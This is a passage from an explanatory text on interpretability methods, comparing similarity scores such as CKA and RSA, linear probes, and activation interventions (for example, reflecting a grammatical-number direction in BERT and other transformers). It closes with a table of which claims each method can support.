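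In simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on whether the layers carried surplus features, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) reliably indicated whether the networks computed the same function only when both belonged to classes of solution that fix the similarities between inputs.

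They then found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such a solution, but good generalisation and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. If an output weight is slightly off, the resulting error is proportional to the activity it multiplies, so surplus activity makes the network more sensitive to this noise. In the linear case, all the networks most robust to noise in the weights have the same matrix of similarities between inputs.

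A nonlinear network's hidden representation can also change while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. This took deliberate optimisation, and the original network, trained from small initial weights, did have a representation that reflected the task. Similarity may therefore be better evidence of function in ordinary trained networks than in the worst case, but how much better depends on training, and the mathematics doesn't settle it.

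Usama and Chang's results from large language models show no sign that more similar layers go with more similar answers. The average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. This difference may be partly an artefact, because the number of problems varied between the groups and small samples raise CKA.

### Intervening on the activations

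Similarity scores and probes are measures of a model's activations that leave them unchanged, so they can't show that the model uses the information detected. To test this, researchers can intervene by changing the activations while the model runs and measuring the effect on its output.

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) located a linear encoding in BERT of whether the subject is singular or plural, and manipulated it. BERT's accuracy in choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" changed as predicted. This shows that BERT uses the encoding to conjugate verbs, whereas a successful probe would have shown only that number can be read from the representations. The study also found that the information is at the subject's position in the embedding layer and has moved to the verb's position by the last layer.

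One way to make such a change is a reflection, which *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses in its study of agreement in models from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Let h be a token's activations, μ the average activations, and q the direction for number, scaled to length 1. A full reflection is

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ) · q] q

If h lies three units on the plural side of the average, h′ lies three units on the singular side, and everything at right angles to q stays the same. The study adjusts the strength of this change for each token and leaves a token unchanged if it is unlikely to involve agreement.

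Interventions can also show that a weakly represented feature matters. In one of the networks with an easy and a hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction for one feature, which reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because it accounted for less variance. A measure that weights directions by variance would have given it little weight.

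An intervention tests only the direction the researcher chooses. This direction is often found with a probe or with principal directions, so the test can share the biases of those methods. A strong change can also mask other mechanisms that contribute to the same behaviour. A positive result does not necessarily show how the feature affects the behaviour. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when changing a feature alters the choice of verb, the feature may act directly, through other features, or both.

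Negative results are harder to interpret. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted whether a model would answer correctly, few answers changed, but switching off a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers in one model. Switching off a head is much cruder because it disturbs everything the head does, but it shows that the models depended on components the first intervention had left intact.

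The table shows how far each method can support five claims about a layer.

| Claim | Similarity score | Probe | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers span the same subspace | Yes, if both have the same number of directions and plain CCA is close to 1 on far more inputs than dimensions | No, it tests one property in one layer | No |
| The property is present | Weak support if a real tagger scores well above one trained on control labels; a low score does not show absence | Yes, if the probe does much better than on a control task; failure may be the probe's fault | Yes, if changing it alters behaviour as predicted |
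| The property is linearly readable | Only if all canonical correlations with the tagger are high, or if CCA uses the labels directly | Yes, with a linear probe and held-out data | Some support, if a change along one direction works as predicted |
| The model uses the property | No | No | Yes, for the behaviour tested; no effect does not rule out use |
| The model learned the property at step t | No, only that the layer changed relative to the tagger | Shows when the property became readable, if checkpoints are early and frequent enough | Shows when the model began to use it, if repeated at each checkpoint |
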